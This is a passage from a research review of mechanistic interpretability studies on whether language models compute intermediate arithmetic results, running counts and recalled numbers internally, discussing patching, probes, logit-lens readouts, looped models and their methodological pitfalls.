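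This is strong evidence that the subspace patch can find an unwritten value that the model uses. But the country is an easy case, because removing the copy left 99% of its directions in place. Intermediate results in arithmetic can be much weaker.

The test for dependence on the operation is less specific, and passing it shows at most that the value is present. In the small transformers it succeeded wherever the value was present, including at positions where the model didn't use it, and it gave one false positive in 270 sets of artificial states.

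### Does the model carry b forward?

Shalev Merin then returned to Kudo and colleagues' problems with Qwen2.5-7B. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, an ordinary probe could read b with an accuracy of 0.64, somewhat higher than in the published paper. The model combined the operands beyond the copy ceiling, but the test for dependence on the operation was inconclusive.

Patching showed more clearly what the model takes from b's equation when the written reasoning is short ("b = 5, a = 6"). Replacing the whole state at the end of the equation changed the written b in 96% of pairs, and so did replacing only the directions for the copied digit. In a small check of 40 pairs in the longer format, where the reasoning repeats the equation, whole-state patches from layer 12 on never changed the written b. This conflicts with the early version of the original study, where similar patches always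 changed the answer, and the reason is unclear.

Asking for direct answers is a better test, because the model can't calculate b in writing. Qwen2.5-7B gets 69% of these problems right. For this test Shalev Merin replaced whole states instead of selected directions, so the result doesn't depend on having found the right directions for b.

The first experiment used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of b:

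- a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, so b = 5 and a = 6
- a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, so b = 4 and a = 6

Five tokens lie between b's equation and the position that produces the answer: the semicolon, the "a" and "?" of the question, and the "a" and "=" that begin the answer line. If the model calculates b early and passes it through these tokens, replacing their states in the first problem with those from the second should insert b = 4. The model would then calculate 1 + 4 and answer 5, which is not the answer to either problem.

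This almost never happened, even with all five states replaced at every layer. For comparison, Shalev Merin replaced the state at the token of the digit that differs, which usually changed the answer to 5. The table gives the results for 1,000 pairs that differ in the first digit of b's equation and 1,000 that differ in the second.

| What the patch replaces | Same answer: model gives the answer predicted from the other b | Different answers: model gives the other problem's answer |
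|---|---|---|
| All five tokens in between | 0.3% and 0.2% | 8.1% and 8.3% |
| The differing digit's own token | 90% and 88% | 99.8% and 99.9% |

So the model doesn't pass b along on its own after the equation. Pairs with the same answer can't show whether it passes along a finished answer, because the patch would replace a 6 with a 6. The second experiment therefore used pairs with the same first equation but different answers, such as 6 and 5. Patching the five tokens made the model give the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, which is clearly above zero but below the 10% threshold Shalev Merin had set in advance for a positive result.

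Most of this effect comes from the "=" just before the answer position. Replacing that token alone gave the other answer in 5–6% of pairs, and replacing the other four together gave it in 1–2%. Replacing the five tokens had little effect before layer 20 of 28. If "=" counts as part of the output, these results fit the published conclusion that the model doesn't solve the problem while reading it. But Shalev Merin located the effect in a follow-up analysis, without predicting beforehand where it would be.

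Replacing the state at the question mark changes the answer in at most 0.1% of pairs, even though an ordinary probe reads b there with an accuracy of up to 0.58, compared with 0.20 for always guessing the most common value. The probe result alone would have suggested that the model uses the state at that token to compute its answer.

The model seems to collect the digits at the answer position late. Replacing the state at a digit's own token still changes the answer in 40–70% of pairs after layer 22, but in almost none after layer 23. Few layers then remain for two additions at the answer position. Llama-3-8B also appears to compute all of A + B + C at the last position, though it collects its operands around the middle of the network.

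It is unclear whether Qwen forms b as a separate step in those last layers. Replacing the state at the answer position after layer 22 produces the answer predicted from the other b in 26% of the same-answer pairs that differ in the second digit. This hints at an order, because in those cases the position already holds information about b's equation but apparently still takes the 1 or 2 from the original prompt. However, that information could be just the copied digit, and the figure is only 6% for pairs that differ in the first digit.

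The model may also not calculate in steps. The same-answer problems use only small digits, and there are 240 combinations of numbers and signs, so the model could have memorised the answer to each one. Larger numbers would make memorisation less plausible, but Qwen would probably solve fewer of those problems directly.

For problems with written reasoning, the tests can't establish whether the model has also calculated b before it starts to write. The copied digit is enough to explain what it writes, but the model could have calculated b without using it.

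### Intermediate results in the logit lens

Some intermediate results do seem to appear at the last position. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3.2 3B on problems such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", where the intermediate result is 9. They report that the intermediate result was the top token at some layer in 63.6% of the 4,401 problems the model solved. However, they describe their method as counting the result if it is among the top ten tokens, which would make the finding much weaker. When the result appeared, it was always between layers 16 and 27, and after the MLP, not after attention.

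This is compatible with the patching results for Qwen, which don't rule out an intermediate result at the answer position. But the 63.6% has no baseline. All operands are between 1 and 9, so an intermediate result is often a number already in the prompt. In 1 × 3 + 4, the intermediate result is 3, which attention could have copied from the prompt. In (5 − 2) × 1, the intermediate result is also the final answer.

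Comparing the correct intermediate result with the one from the wrong order of operations would help. If a model only mixes its inputs, 5 (from 2 + 3) might appear about as often as 9 (from 3 * 3) in "2 + 3 * 3 =". If 9 appears much more often in that problem, and 5 appears more often in "(2 + 3) * 3 =", the intermediate result depends on the structure of the problem. Patching would still be needed to test whether the model uses that result.

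### Models that repeat their layers

Looped language models run the same block of layers several times for each token, so they could in principle complete one step of a problem per loop without writing it out. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, which use four loops. It reports that the models' internal reasoning matches their final answers better than written reasoning does.

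A first search for such steps in Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, found little evidence of them. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the ranks of the intermediate and final results over 16 loops in 67 problems that the model solved, such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked in steps, the 6 should rise in the ranking before the 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, with the final result ranked higher, and in most problems their order reversed around the sixth loop.

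It's hard to conclude much from this. Huginn solves only 19% of the full set of 2,000 problems, so some of the 67 may be lucky guesses. The only baseline was the word "the", so we can't tell whether 6 and 7 rise more than other digits do.

The results also depend heavily on the readout. Huginn has four layers in its loop and two more after it. The logit lens finds numbers after each of the first three layers of the loop but unrelated words after the fourth. If the state is passed through the two closing layers before decoding, numbers appear after the fourth layer but not after the first two. A researcher who tried only one combination of layer and readout could easily conclude that the numbers were missing.

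Extra loops didn't help Huginn much either. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its accuracy without written reasoning rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32 and then stopped improving. Ouro-1.4B does better. Shalev Merin measured 6.5% after one loop, 20% after two and 23% after four. Most of the gain came with the second loop, which also brings large gains on tests without arithmetic, so the improvement needn't come from a hidden chain of steps.

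Most looped models also reach their final next-token prediction early. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) decoded the predictions of eight such models after every loop. This is more reliable than the logit lens in an ordinary model, because each loop ends at the point where the model normally produces its output. In six of the models, 76–89% of the tokens in the answers already had their final top prediction after the first loop. Huginn reached 33% after the first loop and 90% only after 8 to 11. These figures cover every token the models wrote, and many of those are probably easier to predict than the result of a calculation. On arithmetic, Huginn's top prediction changed 1.3 times per token with one-digit operands and 1.7 times with three-digit operands.

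Later loops may repeat work instead of continuing it. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that looped blocks tend to go through the same stages as an ordinary model and repeat them in each loop. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the Jacobian lens's linear maps fail at the boundaries between Ouro's loops, and in Huginn they work over only about two loops.

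The strongest sign of an intermediate result in a looped model comes from Ouro-1.4B. Shalev Merin gave it word problems with the answer a + b − c, such as 30 + 30 − 13 = 47, and examined the state just before the model wrote the last digit. In these problems, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variance and a − b explained 0.4%. In matching problems that needed a − b, a + b explained 0.1% and a − b explained 0.8%. The effect is tiny, but it passes the test for dependence on the operation, with a ratio of 0.63 where 0.30 is required.

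The signal could also arise if the model found the answer, 47, first and the state combines it with a copy of c. Adding c = 13 to 47 gives 60, which equals a + b, so no probe can distinguish this combination from a running total. If Ouro kept a running total, it should already be present at the end of the sentence that gives b, before the model reads c. The test there was inconclusive, though it would probably have detected a total as strong as the later signal.

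It is also unclear whether Ouro uses the value of a + b. Replacing the directions for a + b after each of the first three loops changed the last digit as predicted in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the directions of the answer. Replacing them after several loops was necessary because later loops undo a single early change. Even when Shalev Merin replaced the answer's directions, doing so after only the first loop changed the output in less than 1% of pairs.

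### Describing the steps in words

Activation verbalisers could in principle show a whole series of steps, since they describe a state in a few sentences. On single multiplications in Qwen, the descriptions often contained the right digit, but it was unclear whether the verbaliser had done part of the calculation itself. The same doubt applies to longer problems.

Researchers have tried the open verbalisers on about 900 competition problems that the models had to answer directly. In one of the best cases, Gemma 3 27B was asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The verbaliser's description of the model's state just before the answer mentioned the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the result 2. Most descriptions were far less coherent. A verbaliser could also have inferred the problem and the answer from the state and made up the steps between them.

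Editing the descriptions gave inconclusive results. Asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, Gemma answered 561 instead of 6. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, the smallest of which is 561. When the researchers removed this mention and changed the model's state to match, Gemma gave the right answer. But across 65 problems chosen as promising candidates, such edits corrected 11 answers, while changes taken from a different problem corrected 10.

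## Counting: where the count is held and where it becomes the answer

An addition problem contains its operands as tokens, and most of the models in the previous sections seem to combine them at the final position. A list such as "apple, apple, apple, apple", by contrast, has no token that stands for 4. A model could keep a running count as it reads, so that its state at the fourth "apple" already contains a 4, or it could gather the items at the final position and count them there. For short lists, the evidence favours a running count, at least when the question comes before the list.

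### A running count in the items

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) gave lists of one to nine fruits to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They found the logit lens and the tuned lens too noisy to decode the counts. This makes sense because the token after the third "apple" is a comma, and predicting a comma doesn't require the model to hold the 3 in the format of the token "3".

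Their alternative, CountScope, uses the model itself as the decoder. The researchers give the model a short prompt with a placeholder item and a question about the number of items, replace the placeholder's state with that of an item from another list, and record the answer. If the state of the third "apple" makes the model answer 3, that state contains a 3 in a form the model can use. An item's state tended to produce the item's position in its original list, most clearly when all the items were identical.

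The researchers then tested whether the model continues counting from a transplanted state. Suppose one list has five apples and another has four. They copy the states of the last two apples in the list of five onto the first two apples in the list of four. If each item adds one to the count before it, the remaining two apples should hold 6 and 7, and the model should answer 7. In general, the expected answer is

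$$\tilde r = N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k$$

where $k$ is the number of copied items. The score for each patch is

$$\mathrm{CI} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(P^*(\tilde r)-P(\tilde r)\big)+\big(P(r')-P^*(r')\big)\Big]$$

where $r'$ is the original answer, and $P$ and $P^*$ are probabilities before and after the patch. When the question came first and the researchers copied two items, Qwen scored about 0.9 and gave the expected answer an average probability of 0.82. Llama scored 0.78, with a probability of 0.70.

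Copying only one item still gave Qwen a score of 0.23, but the expected answer had a probability of 0.00. The whole score came from the original answer becoming less likely, so the patch disrupted the count without continuing it.

The effect was also weak when the question came after the list. Copying items together with their commas never gave the expected answer an average probability above 0.23 in either model. Both models still counted identical items as accurately as before (92% for Qwen and 94% for Llama). They may count differently when the task isn't given in advance, or keep a count that is harder to transfer.

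When Hasani and colleagues replaced the last item of a list with the last item of a shorter list, the model's answer tended to fall by one. For example, replacing the last of nine apples with the last of three tended to give 8 instead of 3, so the answer doesn't simply come from the last item. They suggest that the model outputs the highest count present in the list. Support for this is moderate when one item is replaced (a score of 0.25 for Qwen) and stronger when two are (0.49).

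Commas also hold a running count. The third comma tends to produce 4, the place of the next item. When the researchers gave every comma the state of the first one, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 on average for identical items and by 0.97 for different ones. But a model that uses separators can sometimes count without them. With no separators, Qwen still counted identical items correctly in at least 97% of cases, while Llama did so in at most 25%. Irregular separators hurt Qwen far more than missing ones, as its accuracy fell to 8% when random separators replaced some of the commas.

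To find the layers involved, the researchers transplanted an item's states only up to a chosen layer and let the model compute the remaining layers. As the researchers raised this limit from layer 5 to layer 16, counts from 1 to 9 became readable one after another, with small counts first. They conclude that larger counts need more layers, and that depth therefore limits how far a model can count.

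Larger counts may appear in later layers because they need a more precise state, since 8 and 9 differ by a smaller proportion than 1 and 2. The model can't be using one extra layer per item. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models and found that the median model could count up to 50 identical items and the best up to 627, which is more items than it has layers.

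### Does a probe read the count or the length?

Dai and Fan also examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They trained linear readouts of the count at the last token of the prompt, at four depths. The count was readable at all four depths, but most exactly in the early layers, where the rounded readout was right in 69–96% of cases. This figure was 20 to 50 percentage points lower at the last layer.

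An early readout is weak evidence that the model has counted, because in a list of identical items the count rises and falls with the length of the prompt. Suppose an attention head in the first layer attends equally to every token. With $n$ items and $m$ other tokens, the items receive a share of

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

of its attention. With 30 other tokens, the share is 0.250 for ten items and 0.268 for eleven. For lists of 3 to 15 items, a straight line fitted to this share predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.99. A linear probe could therefore read the count almost perfectly after one layer, although the head has only registered how much of the prompt the list takes up.

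Position in the list causes the same problem, since the fourth identical item is always in fourth place. Three kinds of control help:

- Lists that mix the counted item with others, so that the count and the total length vary separately.
- Lists whose items differ in length, so that eleven items can take 11 tokens or 49.
- Transplants that give an item a count that doesn't match its place.

The continued-counting experiment is a transplant of this kind. After the patch, the third item of the list of four holds a 6, although its place in the list hasn't changed. In a grouped list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, CountScope tends to read 4 from the last peach, not 9. But when apples reappear after a long interruption, their count restarts from 1, so the items seem to hold the length of the current run rather than the total for that fruit.

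Dai and Fan used mixed lists and found that the count and the length lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so the models represent a count separate from length. That count is not very precise, though. The models answered correctly on only 10–48% of the mixed lists, and the readout gave the exact count more often than the model's own answer in only three of the six models.

### Edits work at the items, not at the end

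Dai and Fan also tested whether the models use the count readable at the final token. When they moved that token's state along the count direction, the answer almost never changed. They then shifted the count at every item from the middle layers onwards. In three of the six models, the answer moved in the same direction as the shift, by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit. Random shifts of the same size had little effect. Shifting the count had no effect on the other three models.

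In the three models that responded, the final position seems to receive the count from the items in the middle layers. This resembles the test with capital cities, where the country was readable at the last token but only edits at the city's name changed the answer. The result is inconclusive for the models that didn't respond, since they may store the count along other directions.

Dai and Fan also repeated a version of the continued-counting test in larger models. From about layer 8 up, they replaced the states of the last 8 to 12 items with those from another list, and then let the list continue. gpt-oss-20b counted on exactly from the transplanted number in 10 of 13 cases (77%), Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20 (45%) and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18 (39%). Replacing the states with those from a list of the same length changed nothing, so disruption from patching can't explain the result.

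Each model has a length beyond which it usually miscounts. Past that length, the early readout still rises with the true count in all six models, but more slowly, and the last-layer readout falls. Shifting the count at the items also moves the answer by at most 0.1 per unit of shift at these lengths. So the models still encode the rough size of the count, but not its exact value.

### Why a model can miscount when the count is decodable

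Many models miscount lists far shorter than this, even when a probe can find the correct count. Researchers have proposed several explanations that make different predictions.

If late layers suppress the right number, that number should rank first in the logit lens before those layers, and removing them should restore it as the answer. If the count is in a format the unembedding can't convert into the right number, the right number should not rank first at any layer, and removing late layers should not help, but adjusting the unembedding should. If the final position never receives a usable count, changes to the items or to attention should help most. And if different models fail for different reasons, a repair that works in one may fail in another that makes the same mistakes.

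### Suppression by late layers

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how often a letter appears in a word, with the correct answers balanced between 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers across all three. Yet linear probes at the word's last token predicted the correct count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. Probes at the prompt's last token were less accurate, so some of the information may be lost between the two positions.

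The researchers tested the probes on new words, so memorising words can't explain the probes' accuracy. Word length could still explain part of it, because a word with three p's is usually longer than a word with one.

Their main evidence for suppression is the gap between two logit-lens probabilities on prompts the model gets wrong:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{observed answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

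The gap widens in the last layers, mostly because of the final MLP in Llama 3.2 3B, and because of the final attention block and the last two MLPs in Qwen2.5-3B.

But a widening gap doesn't show suppression. Suppose the lens assigns the wrong answer a probability of 1% and the right answer 0.5% before the last layer, then 60% and 25% after it. The gap grows from 0.5 to 35 percentage points, but the right answer has become fifty times more likely and was never ahead. This will happen whenever digits as a group gain probability late and the model answers wrongly. The study also doesn't compare these cases with correct answers, and late MLPs often lower the leading token's logit even when a model is right, as McGrath and colleagues found for factual statements.

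Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, identified more specific components. Given ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces, Llama 3.2 1B answers 8 and the 3B version answers 14. In the 1B model, the lens's top-ranked number changes to 8 at the MLP of layer 14, at 87.5% of the model's depth. In the 3B model, it changes from 10 to 14 at the MLP of layer 26.

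Venkatesh concludes that these MLPs overwrite a correct count. But in the smaller model, the top number before the MLP is 12 for every list length tested from 8 to 15, so the MLP replaces one fixed number with another. In the larger model, the top number before the MLP is 10 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 items, which is correct only for the 10-item list. The evidence that the models hold the exact count comes from probes trained on lists of 3 to 15 identical words. In these prompts, length and count always change together, and the attention share alone could produce the probes' $R^2$ above 0.99 from the first layer.

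### A count in the wrong format

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) attributes counting errors to the unembedding. Garcia trained probes for the count in Qwen3-8B and compared their directions with the unembedding rows that produce the digits' logits. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was at most 0.032 at every layer, compared with about 0.013 for random directions. For multiple-choice questions, which the model answers well, the cosine between the probe and the rows for the answer letters was 0.31 to 0.48.

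Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, in *The Unembedding Bottleneck*, reach the same conclusion for single-digit counts in six models. They found that a trained correction to the unembedding, affecting about 0.001% of the parameters, restored accuracy by up to 80%.

Garcia's results give a strong reason to doubt that the angle causes the errors. On more natural counting questions, such as how many dogs someone saw in a park, Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7% of the time. The cosine on these questions was 0.015, as low as on the artificial prompts where the model chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time. If the angle prevented the model from reading the count, the model should have failed on both kinds of prompt.

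The measurement may also miss the part of the state that matters. A probe's direction is the one that best predicts the count, which needn't be the direction in which the model's state changes with the count. When Garcia used the difference between average states instead, the cosine was 0.038, about three times the random level. The model's choice between digits depends on which has the higher logit, so the comparison should be with the differences between the digits' rows. The rows are quite similar (an average cosine of 0.735), and the part they share can't favour one digit over another.

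Formatting probably explains some of the failures. With the whole vocabulary available, the model's top token was never the right digit, and the main competitors were spaces, line breaks and punctuation. If the model writes a space before its number, a test that reads only the next token will count a correct answer as wrong. The unmodified model's accuracy in free generation ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on the prompt and the number of tokens allowed.

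### The same mistake with different causes

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat models on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The models failed in different ways, which is evidence against a single limit on reading long lists causing all the errors. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were almost always too low. Qwen 2.5 32B had trouble with odd numbers. On lists of common words, its accuracy for 10 to 15 items was 100%, 5%, 75%, 25%, 85% and 0%, and it often gave a neighbouring even number. Gemma 2 27B also favoured even numbers, but less strongly, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B did not.

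Splitting words into more tokens didn't explain the errors. All seven models counted random strings better than common words, although the strings used about four times as many tokens. This also shows that the models don't simply convert the length of the prompt into an answer.

When the models were wrong, a probe on the last layer found the true count in 85–96% of cases. But the researchers trained it on common one-token words, so it could have read the length of the prompt instead of the count. The probe also seems to have a limited range. A version trained on lists of up to 10 items predicted about 10 for every list of 11 to 15.

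Another difficulty is that Qwen and Gemma write one digit per token. The probe reads the state that produces the first "1", which is correct whether the model goes on to write 11 or 12. The mistake happens one position later, so the probe shows that information about the count was available just before the model needed it, but doesn't show that it was present where the model chose the wrong digit.

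Ait Hou and colleagues also applied the logit lens at that later position. On lists of 11, 13 and 15 items that the models miscounted, the right second digit led in the middle layers and the wrong one overtook it in the late layers, in two Qwen models and in Gemma 27B. This result fits suppression better than the widening gap in letter counting does, because the right digit was ahead first. It doesn't fit the explanation that the count is held in an unreadable format, at least for these errors. A baseline would still help. For 11, the lens could favour the second "1" just because the model has already written a "1", so the results for 13 and 15 are more informative.

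### Which changes restored the right answer

| Study | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | Commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces | Llama 3.2 3B answers 10 instead of 14 |
| Venkatesh | Late MLP's output set to zero | Llama 3.2 1B: no errors corrected |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Late MLP's output multiplied by −0.5 | Odd-length errors corrected: Qwen 32B 20%, Qwen 14B 25%, Gemma 27B 5.5% |
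| Garcia | Nine digit rows of the unembedding retrained | Qwen3-8B: 13.7% to 60.7% if only digits are allowed, 0% in free generation |
| Garcia | Small trained correction to attention | Qwen3-8B: 7.2% to 83.1% in free generation |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Model lists the items before answering | Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 2 32B: about 97–100% |

Removing late MLPs only partly supports the suppression explanation. In Llama 3.2 3B, Venkatesh also replaced the layer 26 MLP's output with its average from lists of different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 items, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. These answers follow the count much better than a constant 14, so the MLP does seem to suppress a roughly correct number. Some of the improvement may come from the inserted average, because the model answers 11 on a list of ten different words, but that can't explain why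 its answers rise with list length.

In Qwen 32B, reversing the MLP's output corrected 84 answers across the full test but made 182 correct answers wrong. This looks more like a shift in which numbers the model tends to output than the release of a suppressed count. The early results also greatly overstated the correction rate. Reversing the output at the best layer corrected six of eight failures, but when Ait Hou and colleagues chose the layer on half of the failures and tested it on the other half, the rate fell to 20%. In Gemma it fell from about 69% to 5.5%.

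Gemma and Qwen therefore make similar mistakes but respond differently to the same repair. This is evidence that the mistakes have different causes, although the repair may just need a different layer or strength in Gemma. Moving the state towards the average state for the right count corrected 28–43% of the errors in all three models, but in Gemma it also reduced accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists the model had counted correctly.

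Retraining is weaker evidence about the original cause, because training on counting problems can teach a model a new way to produce the answer. Garcia compared corrections to different parts of Qwen3-8B in a single training run. Correcting only the MLPs brought accuracy in free generation to 96%, even though the right digit still ranked 3,384th in the last-layer logit lens. Correcting attention raised the digit to 9th, but accuracy reached only 63.5%. This suggests that poor alignment with the unembedding was not the main obstacle, since the attention correction improved the digit's rank more but restored fewer answers.

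The final position may instead fail to receive a usable count, which would also explain why the attention correction works and why edits work at the items but not at the end. To distinguish this from suppression, a researcher could take the item states from a list the model counts correctly, such as one with commas, and transplant them into a list of the same length that it miscounts, such as one with spaces. If the final position hadn't received a usable count, the answer should improve. If a late MLP responds to the spaces and overrides the count, the error should remain until the researcher also replaces that MLP's output.

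## Numbers copied from the prompt or recalled from memory

A late emergence layer is evidence of calculation only if numbers that need no calculation emerge earlier. Copying and recall tasks can test this. In a copying task, the prompt contains the answer, as in "Paul has 7 pens and 12 cups. How many cups does Paul have?" In a recall task, the model learned the answer in training, as with the year of Karl Popper's birth or the atomic number of magnesium. Neither task involves arithmetic, so a pattern they share with addition can't be a sign of arithmetic.

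### Copied numbers also arrive late

Dai and Fan compared three tasks in the six open models they used to study counting: counting items, repeating a number from the prompt, and giving the value of a named key in a short list. They call the last task retrieval, but it is a form of copying because the value is in the prompt.

At each layer, they replaced the whole state at the final position with the state from a prompt with a different answer. The table gives the first layer, as a share of the model's depth, at which at least 80% of these replacements made the model produce the first token of the other answer.

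| Model | Copying | Value of a key | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83% | 87% | 93% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 83% | 75% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 90% | 95% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 81% | 85% |

For copied numbers, the patch starts to work only 75–90% of the way through the layers. When the patch is applied earlier, attention in later layers can probably read the original number from the prompt again and override it. The patch starts to work earlier for counting than for copying in three models, later in two, and at the same depth in one.

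Calculated answers don't have a typical depth by this kind of test either. Patching works from layer 17 of 32 (53% of the depth) for three-digit additions in Llama 3 8B, but reaches its full effect only at layer 24 of 28 (86%) for multiplications in Qwen2.5-7B, which is within the range for copying. A copied number can arrive very late because it needs no further computation, whereas operands must arrive early enough for later layers to combine them.

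Dai and Fan also tested the answer-token subspace, the set of directions that the unembedding uses to score the possible answers. At the last layer, replacing only the part of the state in this subspace transferred the other answer every time in five of the six models, for all three tasks. Replacing the rest of the state never transferred it, although in the counting task the rest held 74–99% of the difference between the states. In Gemma, the right digit ranked above the other digits after the subspace was replaced, but below a non-digit token.

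Dai and Fan point out that part of this result is unavoidable, because changing the state along those directions changes the answers' logits by construction. The depth at which the effect appears is more informative. The subspace is part of the whole state, so it is unlikely to determine the answer before the whole state does. The table therefore suggests that the answer enters the subspace in late layers in all three tasks, and Dai and Fan conclude that the subspace is a general output channel for numbers.

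gpt-oss-120b shows one possible difference between the tasks. From layer 20 to layer 26 of 36, its state already determines the count, but not through the answer-token subspace. That subspace takes over at layer 27, which is also where patching starts to work for copied numbers. The count therefore spends about seven layers in another format, while the copied number may arrive ready to output. But patching works from layer 23 for the value of a key, so a gap of this kind may not be specific to counting.

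### Which components have the effect

Tasks differ more clearly in which components affect the answer than in timing. Stolfo and colleagues repeated their patching experiment in GPT-J with copying questions like the one about Paul, and with factual questions from LAMA, a benchmark of general knowledge. MLPs in the second half of the layers at the final position accounted for 40.2% of the MLPs' total indirect effect for arithmetic, 8.7% for copying and 4.2% for facts.

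In copying, the largest effect was at the item's name in the question, with a weaker one at the end of the prompt in layers 14 to 20. In factual recall, the largest effect was in early MLPs at the subject of the question, such as "Paris" when the answer is "France". This fits the usual account of recall, summarised in *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), in which information about the relation and the subject moves to the last position and attention heads extract the answer there. In GPT-J's arithmetic, attention seems to bring in the operands, and the late MLPs then seem to carry the result.

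The figure for facts also shows that a change in the answer does not by itself explain the 40.2%. The answer changes in the factual pairs too, yet the late MLPs' share there is about the same as in pairs of arithmetic problems with the same result (4.4%).

However, these are shares of a total that differs between tasks, so the late MLPs' share can change even if their effect doesn't. Suppose the late MLPs have an effect of 4 in both arithmetic and recall, while the other MLPs together have an effect of 6 in arithmetic and 96 in recall. The late share would be 40% in arithmetic and 4% in recall. A paper that makes this comparison should therefore report the effects as well as the shares.

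Stolfo and colleagues also ranked the 4,096 numbers in the layer 19 MLP's output vector by their effect on the answer in each task, then checked how many of the top 400 were the same across tasks. They call these numbers neurons, though other studies use that word for units inside the MLP. Two random rankings would share 9.8% of their top 400 on average.

| Tasks compared | Overlap in the top 400 |
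|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits and in number words | 50% |
| Arithmetic and copying | 22–23% |
| Arithmetic and facts | 9–10% |

Judging by the first two rows, the overlap seems to depend more on how the model gets its answer than on which token it writes. Arithmetic in digits overlaps by half with arithmetic in words, although they produce different tokens, "12" and "twelve". It overlaps much less with copying, which can produce the same token.

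But the prompts may explain some of the difference. The two arithmetic tasks use the same kind of question with operands in the same places, while the copying task is a short story about Paul's belongings. A closer control would be the prompt "What is the first number in 143 + 81?", which keeps the operands but requires no addition. The measure also doesn't account for the size of each effect, as Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge.

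The comparison with facts has a bigger problem. The factual questions need no calculation, but their answers are also names rather than numbers, and either difference from arithmetic could explain why the overlap is no better than chance. To separate these explanations, we need questions whose answers are recalled numbers.

### What is known about recalled numbers

Only a few studies have looked at recalled numbers inside language models, and none measures each layer's effect on both a recalled number and a sum in the same model.

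*The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) comes closest to a logit-lens study. Lei and Cooper gave Llama 3 8B the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is " and decoded every layer, including the final normalisation. The answer, 12, entered the top 50 tokens in much later layers than simple tokens such as spaces and "and". But linear probes predicted the atomic numbers of 50 elements well from the middle layers.

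This resembles addition, where probes also succeed several layers before the lens, but this task requires no addition. A gap between probes and the lens is therefore not a sign of calculation either. However, the lens result comes from a single prompt, and the probes may predict only an approximate value. For the numbers 1 to 50, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.95 would still typically be off by about three. Each element also appeared in eleven phrasings, so unless the test set holds out whole elements, a probe can learn which number goes with which element.

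Lei and Cooper also tried to make a model produce a chosen atomic number. In Llama 3.1 70B, they fitted a map between an element's place in the periodic table and the model's state at layer 20 of 80. They used the map to predict the state for an element they had left out of the fit, and inserted that state at the last word of "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element". With the best map, 72% of the answers were within 2 of the intended number. With shuffled atomic numbers, the share was 10%, which is what guessing would give.

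This shows that a state a quarter of the way through the layers can influence which number the model writes. It doesn't show that the model recalled the number, because the prompt names no element and the researchers built the atomic number into the inserted state. One control, which used a prompt about plain numbers instead of elements, also did fairly well, with 48% of the answers within 2, compared with 38% for elements when the map used only a straight line.

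After layer 30, the patch stopped working because the model began to write words instead of numbers. Lei and Cooper suggest that the unpatched positions had already determined what kind of token would come next. The limit at layer 30 is therefore not evidence that the model has finished recalling the number by then.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, shifted numbers that a model really does recall. They asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and recorded its state at the last token of each name, 30% of the way through the layers. A regression then found the directions that best predict the year the model gives. To edit the answer for a new person, they added a multiple of one direction to the states around the name, in five neighbouring layers:

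$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha u$$

Here $u$ is the direction of the edit and $\alpha$ is its strength. The unedited model correctly outputs 1902 as Karl Popper's birth year. As $\alpha$ rose along one direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. With a negative $\alpha$, the answer fell to 1882 and then 1880.

Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the year was 0.84, where 1 would mean that a stronger edit always gave a later year. The correlation was 0.88 for the elevation of places and 0.65 for population. Some population answers were absurd. For the German town of Zittau, edits raised the answer from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world when the training data was written.

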